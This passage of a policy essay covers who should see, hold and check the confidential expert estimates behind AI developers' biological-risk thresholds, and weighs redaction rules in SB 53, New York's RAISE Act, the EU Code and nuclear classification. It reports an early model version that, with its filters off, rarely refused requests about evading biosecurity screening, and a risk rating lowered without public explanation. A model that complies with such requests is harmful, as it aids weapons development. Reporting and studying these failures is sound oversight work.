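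A labelled duration table for a serious pathway would belong at the highest access level. A critic who wants to check a developer's 100-hour threshold needs the table for a specific project, and could describe that project in a paragraph.

Carter and Butchello relax the conditions for hosted tools because the host can monitor how people use them and keep its safeguards in place. The holder of a duration table could likewise answer questions about it without handing it over. But a table contains far less information than an AI model, so critics could extract all of it with far fewer questions. If a critic knows that a step takes between 1 and 1,000 hours, four well-chosen yes-or-no answers narrow the range until its upper end is about 1.5 times its lower end. Twenty answers would do this for all five steps of the organ. The holder would have to limit the total number of questions from all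 critics, since they can share answers.

A US national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's case studies keeps even tighter control. Its detailed model of how epidemics might unfold in the United States is available only to federal agencies. The laboratory runs scenarios at an agency's request and explains the output in a series of briefings. The agency gets expert help interpreting the results and doesn't receive the model itself, but the laboratory has few options for publishing its work. An evaluator could brief a parliamentary committee on a duration table in the same way, with someone present to explain the tools and skill level on which the estimates are based.

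The critic could also have a calculation run on the figures without seeing them. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose a five-tier system of controls for the data that developers use to train biological AI models. A related article in *Science* draws on OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, according to the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Researchers using OpenSAFELY write code that runs on patients' records, but they don't see the records. The critic could similarly write a formula that forecasts when models will reach the longest step, and ask the holder to run it on the real durations. The holder would still have to check that the result didn't reveal the figures, because it can be possible to work out a duration from a forecast date.

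### Who could hold the table?

An evaluator that doesn't want to control access to the table itself could give it to another organisation to manage. IBBIS is an obvious candidate because it already has a procedure and a committee. Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was talking to others with potentially hazardous information about managing access to theirs.

Another possible holder of developers' confidential estimates is the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes its mission and funding. The lab will be an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money, and will employ specialists in both biology and AI. Its first jobs are to help detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Holding the estimates would be an extra task, but it would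 suit the lab's staff.

The lab's funding would make that task awkward. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, so as much as two-thirds of the initial £300 million would come from companies whose thresholds the lab would be checking. According to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, the companies' support consists largely of credits for using their models. The arrangement also includes trusted access to the most capable models. The government could replace lost cash, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models. A lab that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

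The UK AI Security Institute is a third option. The same announcement included extra money for the institute, which Reid, in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates leading models. Taxpayers fund it, so it depends less on the companies for money, but its work with Anthropic is voluntary. Reid reports that Britain is trying to be an "honest broker" in monitoring AI, so it would probably welcome the job.

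Researchers in other countries might not trust a single government to hold the figures. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some international users would find it hard to take part in a platform run by the US government. A British institute could face the same objection, especially if it also decided which foreign researchers were trustworthy.

### Leaks

Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If every reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the table in a given year, the chance of a leak with ten readers is about 10% within one year and 40% within five. With a hundred readers, it is 63% within one year.

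The benefit of extra readers levels off much sooner. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a particular mistake, five readers will find it 83% of the time and ten will find it 97% of the time. Another ninety would add risk but almost no benefit. But this assumes that the readers would overlook different things. Ten specialists who trained in the same two laboratories may all miss the same error, so a varied group is more important than a large one.

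Non-disclosure agreements are weak protection for a duration table because anybody who reads it can remember a figure, such as the 200 hours that the voicing takes. Copying a leading AI model means copying an enormous file, which a security team has some chance of noticing.

The best protection may be to give each reader only part of the table, because few of them need all of it:

| Reader | Question | What they need to see |
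| --- | --- | --- |
| Leather worker | Is 40 hours right for the bellows? | The bellows row and its assumptions |
| Critic of the threshold | Is 100 hours too high? | The five durations, without names |
| Developer's safeguards team | Which requests need the most protection? | The names of the longest steps |
| Specialist with access to old records | Is a step missing, or wrongly described? | Everything |

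A careless leather worker could then reveal one duration but not the bottleneck. OpenAI split up the tasks in its 2024 study for a similar reason. But a reader who sees only one row can't notice an error in how the rows fit together, so at least a few people have to see everything. For example, two experts might both leave out refitting the bellows because each assumed the other had counted it.

### People who don't get in

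A developer may least trust the critics who are most likely to find fault with its threshold. The Forum lists the kinds of people who might belong to a trusted network, but doesn't say who would choose them or how someone could appeal. If the developer chooses the members, it can leave out a persistent critic without giving a reason. IBBIS explains its refusals, which is much better, and any holder of a duration table could do the same.

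Even a fair committee may exclude too many people. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, another co-author of the Microsoft study, described the study's review at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers disagreed widely about what was safe to publish, depending on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because authors can end up removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

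A committee that admits readers only by unanimous vote would have the same problem. If seven members each have an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless applicant, the committee will reject 52% of such applicants. If a majority vote decides, it will reject fewer than 1 in 300. Real members would often object to the same applicants, which narrows the gap, but the voting rule can still matter more than how cautious each member is.

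Clear instructions also help reviewers agree. Nick Sofroniew told the workshop that his company, EvolutionaryScale, had asked reviewers of its protein model to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and that they had agreed with one another fairly easily. Diggans's reviewers had a harder job because nobody could safely test whether the designs that worried them would work. Reviewers of a duration table for a weapons pathway would have the same problem.

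Carter and Butchello found that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automatic check, to make these judgments. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested at the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources could help design the rules. Those in poorer countries have a strong claim to be included, since an epidemic caused by a misjudged threshold in California could reach their countries within weeks, and they may have fewer vaccines and hospital beds.

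Some people who would qualify won't apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves in case their research interests make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Academics also have little to gain professionally. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, observes that these committees reward open publications and software but mostly wouldn't count a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. A researcher who spends a month checking a confidential table and can't publish the findings may have even less to show such a committee. A holder might have to pay its reviewers, and would then need to find the money.

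Controlling access also costs money. In Carter and Butchello's case studies, a small international organisation that holds sensitive data on DNA screening expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly pay lawyers to draft its agreements. A one-page duration table would cost less to store than a biological AI model, but checking each reader would cost about the same.

The terms of access also determine what a reader can do if they disagree with the developer. Suppose a reviewer sees that the longest step takes 60 hours and the developer has set its threshold at 100. Under a strict non-disclosure agreement, the reviewer can complain only to the developer. The agreement could instead let every reviewer publish one of three findings: the threshold is low enough, it is too high, or the evidence is too weak to tell. If the reviewer announced that the 100-hour threshold was too high,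 an attacker might learn that the longest step takes less than 100 hours, but not which step it is.

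## Who decides what is withheld, and who checks the decision?

A developer that redacts part of a duration table to protect the public also hides how good its evidence was. Suppose the developer with the 100-hour threshold asked two organ builders how long the voicing takes. One said 60 hours and the other 340, and the developer recorded the average, 200. A critic who saw both answers would object that, if the first builder is right, models will probably be able to do the voicing before the safeguards arrive. If the developer redacts the row, the critic sees only that something is missing and can't tell whether two builders disagreed or ten agreed on 200.

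Letting the developer decide what to withhold is a problem even when the developer is honest. The staff who decide what is too dangerous to publish usually also want to release the model, so they may find it easy to believe that an embarrassing figure is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues point to older industries where companies presented safety evidence selectively. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Unlike those companies, a developer with a table for a weapons pathway can argue that publishing honest figures would endanger the public, and may well be right.

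### A rating that reportedly changed

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 shows how hard it can be to judge a developer's decision from outside. The company said in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) that it would treat gpt-5-thinking, the system's model for harder problems, as "High" in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this and was applying the rating and its safeguards as a precaution.

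The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn after its release, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees had kept finding problematic answers in the meantime. The Journal also reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons, and that OpenAI had suspended their accounts without reporting them to the authorities.

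OpenAI's published replies are mostly about its safeguards. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, reports that the company told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons and that it refers credible threats to law enforcement. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* quotes a spokesperson who described the safeguards as "significantly stronger" and said the company evaluates every model before release. None of these three accounts includes OpenAI's reason for lowering the rating or shows whether it told the public at the time.

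There could have been a good reason to lower the rating. A company that gives a model a high rating as a precaution ought to lower it if later tests rule out the danger, since unnecessary safeguards hinder legitimate research. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. But the same concern gives a company a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more without knowing the new evidence.

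OpenAI could have given the date of the change, the new level and the kind of test that justified it without helping anyone build a weapon. A year after the GPT-5 card, OpenAI announced it was treating its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry. Someone who compared only the ratings in the two cards would see the same level in both.

### What California and New York let developers remove

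California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has explicit rules on redaction. The law, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

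A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then say what kind of material it removed and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer could easily justify redacting a duration table for a biological weapon on public safety grounds. If it had paid specialists for the estimates, it might instead call them a trade secret. That should make readers more suspicious, because the cost of an estimate has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. The law does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but it does not require anyone to approve redactions before the document is published.

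The larger gap is that the developer may never need to redact the table. The law calls for summaries of risk assessments, and a summary can omit a table without indicating that it existed. The duties to describe, justify and retain apply to information that a developer redacts from a published document, so they would probably not apply to a table that appeared only in an internal memo. A developer that published the table with two rows redacted would therefore have to explain more than one that never mentioned it.

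State officials wouldn't automatically see the table either. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the law doesn't tell them to attach the unredacted versions of their public reports. The state's attorney general might obtain the full text in an investigation, which could matter because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If a developer claimed to have hidden the voicing estimate for public safety when the real reason was that its two experts disagreed, the retained text could help prove the claim false.

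The GPT-5 report points to another gap. SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to announce that it has lowered a model's rating. The law requires a new risk summary when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and a published justification within 30 days when it materially changes its framework. Neither requirement applies if the developer lowers the rating of an unchanged model under an unchanged framework, though leaving the old rating on its website might still break the rule against misleading statements.

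New York has copied most of California's law. The grounds for redaction, the duty to explain and the five years of retention in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, so a duration table would get the same treatment. Unlike California, New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, which gives critics slightly more to hold them to. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

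New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Developers will pay for the office, and it can make rules, which it might use to define an adequate description of a redaction. A developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

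### What European officials see

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, distinguishes between the copy of a document that goes to the regulator and the copy that goes to the public. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

Companies that sign must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining how they assessed the serious risks and why they consider those risks acceptable. They may not redact this copy unless national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove anything from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

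If a developer relied on the organ table to set its 100-hour threshold, the AI Office should therefore see the reasoning that connects the 200 hours to the 100, and it could ask for the table if the report left it out. The public might read only that the developer had compared the threshold with expert estimates. The European approach is better than the American ones at exposing weak evidence to somebody, but it does less for critics outside government, who have to trust that the office has time to read the estimates closely and staff who can tell good ones from bad.

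### When the government decides

For nuclear weapons, US law takes the decision away from the developer. Under the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, almost all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it. If organ restoration came under the act, the table would be secret from the moment a builder wrote down the hours, even if she had worked them out from library books.

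When someone other than the developer decides what is withheld, the developer's conflict of interest is removed, since it can't reveal favourable figures and hide unfavourable ones. But outsiders can no longer check anything, and the developer may know little more than they do, as with the nuclear-risk tests of Claude.

The rule has also proved hard to enforce against people who work from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work by Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article. The attempt to suppress the article made it far more famous, as had happened with the milk paper.

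Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allowed officials to classify information about weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government owned it, controlled it or had it produced. A table that a company commissions with its own money wouldn't normally qualify. The government could bring it under the order by commissioning the work itself, but classifying the table would keep it from most of the people who might find mistakes.

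Officials have their own reasons to hide things, so the 2009 order forbade them to classify information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment. It also required them to set a date or event for declassification, and provided a panel to hear appeals. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers a similar power to withhold information, but with no expiry date or appeal.

| Rule | Can the public be refused the table? | Who else sees it? |
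| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, through redaction or omission from a summary | Nobody automatically |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Yes, in the same ways | Nobody automatically, though the new office can make rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | The AI Office, if the table is part of the risk report |
| US nuclear classification | Yes, and the developer may not publish it | People with a clearance who need it for their work |

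### A signed statement from someone who has looked

A developer can also volunteer to have its redactions checked. Under STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer omits details that are too sensitive to publish, gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in its report.

The standard covers how well a developer reports its tests, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions. Under its threat relevance criteria, a developer reports which dangerous ability a test measures, which threat model that ability belongs to, and what result would "rule in" or "rule out" concern. For the organ, a developer would have to explain that a small practice set stands in for the voicing and say what score would show that a model can't do the real job. Revealing what the practice set stands in for could help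 someone identify the bottleneck, so a developer might want to tell only the third party.

The standard's criteria on human baselines include how the developer recruited people, how it got their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one isn't appropriate or feasible and offer another comparison. Real weapons steps usually have no human baseline, because nobody can lawfully time them. An expert's estimate of 200 hours could serve as the comparison, and the standard would then require the developer to explain the estimate.

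STREAM also calls for disclosure of any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results. To comply, the developer with two organ builders would have to disclose that the builders disagreed, or let the third party do so. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires this. Judging by the graded model reports described earlier, few developers have come close to meeting STREAM's standard.

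An attestation's usefulness depends on its wording. "We have reviewed the redacted material" would be true of almost any table, even a bad one. For the organ, a useful attestation would confirm that the institute saw every builder's estimate, agrees that the longest step takes more than 100 hours, and found that nothing withheld undermines the developer's public conclusion. An institute that had seen the answers of 60 and 340 hours couldn't honestly sign this.

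The developer can still influence the result in several ways. It chooses the third party, and under STREAM it may use an attestation whenever it reasonably believes that publishing a detail would be against the public interest. It could also receive an unfavourable statement and publish nothing, leaving readers to assume that it never asked for one. Letting the reviewer publish separately would prevent this. So would naming the reviewer before the review starts, because readers would then notice a missing statement.

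SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is an example of separate publication. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, including a version with the biological safeguards removed. It found that when OpenAI switched off the model's usual separate filters, an early version rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had always refused them.

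SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release, and published its findings on 2 December. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes fix a problem that an outside tester finds in private, and will accept a public account of it afterwards. It isn't evidence about thresholds, because a tester can show that a model refuses dangerous requests without seeing how the developer decided which abilities were dangerous. The findings were also published two weeks after release, too late to inform public debate about whether to release the model.

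The pool of possible reviewers is small. Staff from SecureBio, METR and GovAI helped write STREAM, and these groups also design tests or analyse the risks. They know the subject well, but a developer that hired one of them to attest to its compliance would be relying on a group whose staff helped write the standard. A government institute may be more independent of the standard, though it too may depend on developers for early access.

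Outside checks are also uncommon in the research that developers draw on. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten had a substantial discussion of their own limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with an outside check could be as high as 28%. Still, researchers seem much more willing to admit uncertainty than to have someone else examine it.

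Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, commits it to publishing regular risk reports. In some circumstances, Anthropic must also appoint outside reviewers with no major conflicts of interest, show them a report with few or no redactions, and let them publicly review its reasoning. Anthropic said at the time that its models didn't yet require such a review and that it was running trials.

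Such a review would mostly solve the problem of the two organ builders if the report included the duration estimates and the reviewers knew enough biology to question them. But Anthropic wrote the conditions that trigger a review and appoints the reviewers. It also disclosed no outside review of chemical and biological risks for Claude Mythos 5.1, even though redaction is easiest to justify for those risks.

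### Scoring the hazard

A reviewer can quickly assess what to withhold using the five-by-five matrix of probability and impact associated with RAND, a US policy research organisation. The reviewer rates the likelihood and severity of a harm, each from 1 to 5, and the position on the grid shows how much caution the item needs. Many users of such grids multiply the two ratings.

Suppose a reviewer gives the full organ table a probability of 3 and an impact of 4, for a score of 12. Without the step names, the probability falls to 2 and the score to 8. If the rule is to withhold anything that scores 10 or more, the evaluator can publish the five durations but not the names. The method takes minutes, and the reviewer has to say whether they are worried about a likely harm or a severe one.

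However, multiplying the ratings can rank items in the wrong order. Suppose each level on both scales is ten times the level below, which is a natural way to cover a wide range. An item rated 1 for probability and 5 for impact scores 5, while an item rated 2 for probability and 3 for impact scores 6, so the second looks worse. But the first is a tenth as likely and a hundred times as harmful, so its expected harm is ten times greater. Adding the ratings would rank them correctly, with 6 for the first and 5 for the second. Information about mass-casualty weapons tends to combine low probability with high impact, which is where multiplying distorts the ranking most.

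Reviewers can also mistakenly rate the harm of an attack, when they should rate only the harm that publication would add. An attack with a biological weapon would get a 5 for impact, and a careless reviewer might give the same rating to every fact about such an attack, including facts in any textbook. For a duration table, the added harm depends on what attackers could have worked out for themselves, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Two honest reviewers could easily differ by a level, and in the example above, one level of probability determines whether the durations are published.

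The grid also doesn't record what outsiders lose when a document is withheld. A table that would expose a badly placed threshold gets the same score as an equally risky table that nobody needs. A reviewer could rate the benefit of publication on a second grid, but would then have to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk, and no grid can settle that. The grid is most useful for sorting a large number of documents into those that obviously don't need a meeting and those that do.

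### A committee and a public log

A slower procedure leaves a record that others can check. In a July 2026 paper, Navaie proposes a code of conduct for AI safety research that includes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on information hazards. The code is meant to make claims open to audit, and Navaie states that following it wouldn't certify any system as safe. Such a procedure needs a review committee, a signed justification, a public log and a date for revisiting the decision. The organ table shows how these could work.

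The evaluator first submits the full table, including every builder's estimate, to a committee and proposes withholding the step names and the assumptions behind the hours. A sensible committee would include an organ builder, a specialist in what attackers can do, and a critic of the developer, and would exclude anyone whose bonus depends on the release. An outside body should appoint at least some of the members, because the original conflict of interest remains if the developer picks them all.

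The critic would ask whether the withheld material weakens the developer's case. Here it does, because one builder's estimate is below the threshold. The committee could still agree to withhold the names but require the developer to publish the range of its experts' estimates for the longest step, which was 60 to 340 hours. The public could then see that the threshold may be too high, without the volunteers learning which step to worry about.

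The committee has to explain in a signed justification what harm it expects from publication and why a smaller redaction wouldn't prevent it. The signatures let outsiders hold the members responsible if the reason turns out to be false. Members who fear harassment could sign a copy for the regulator and be listed by role in the public version.

The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
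| --- | --- |
| Document | Analysis behind the 100-hour threshold |
| Withheld | Step names and working assumptions |
| Ground | Public safety |
| People who saw the full version | Review committee, government institute |
| Did the withheld material weaken the developer's case? | In part, and the range of estimates is published |
| Next review | In three months, or when a model's horizon reaches 80 hours |

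The entry should describe the table as a whole so that it doesn't reveal which row worried the committee. Entries become more useful as they accumulate. If the committee has approved all 40 of a developer's requests to withhold material, readers can start to wonder whether it is really checking them. A committee with an independent 10% chance of refusing each request would have only about a 1.5% chance of approving 40 in a row. The developer may have learned to make only reasonable requests, but it should be asked to show some that it dropped.

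The review date has to allow for how fast models improve. If the best model's horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach the 100-hour threshold in a little over five months. A six-month or annual review would come too late to move the threshold. Triggering the review when the horizon reaches a set length is safer than fixing a date, because the pace of improvement may change.

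At the review, the committee might find that someone else has published equally good estimates, in which case hiding the names no longer achieves much. Or it might find that the developer has since timed a better proxy and the estimate for the voicing has fallen to 80 hours. It could then require the developer to announce that the threshold is too high, without naming the step. The committee can't reverse a decision to publish, which is a reason to release the durations first and consider the names later.

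The hardest part of review may be doing it quickly enough. SecureBio had 22 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the public release. A committee that meets monthly could miss that period entirely, so it would have to decide what to withhold from the table of step durations before testing begins. It can do this because the durations don't depend on the model being tested.

Nobody has yet shown that such a committee makes better decisions than a developer's own staff. Navaie tested the code's scoring system on eight papers and reports an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that the code can be applied consistently to published papers, which is easier than judging a secret table. Navaie also expects the first organisation to adopt the code to be at a disadvantage, because it would take on work and scrutiny that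 its rivals avoid. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same log from every developer. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions, which covers some of what the log entries would contain.
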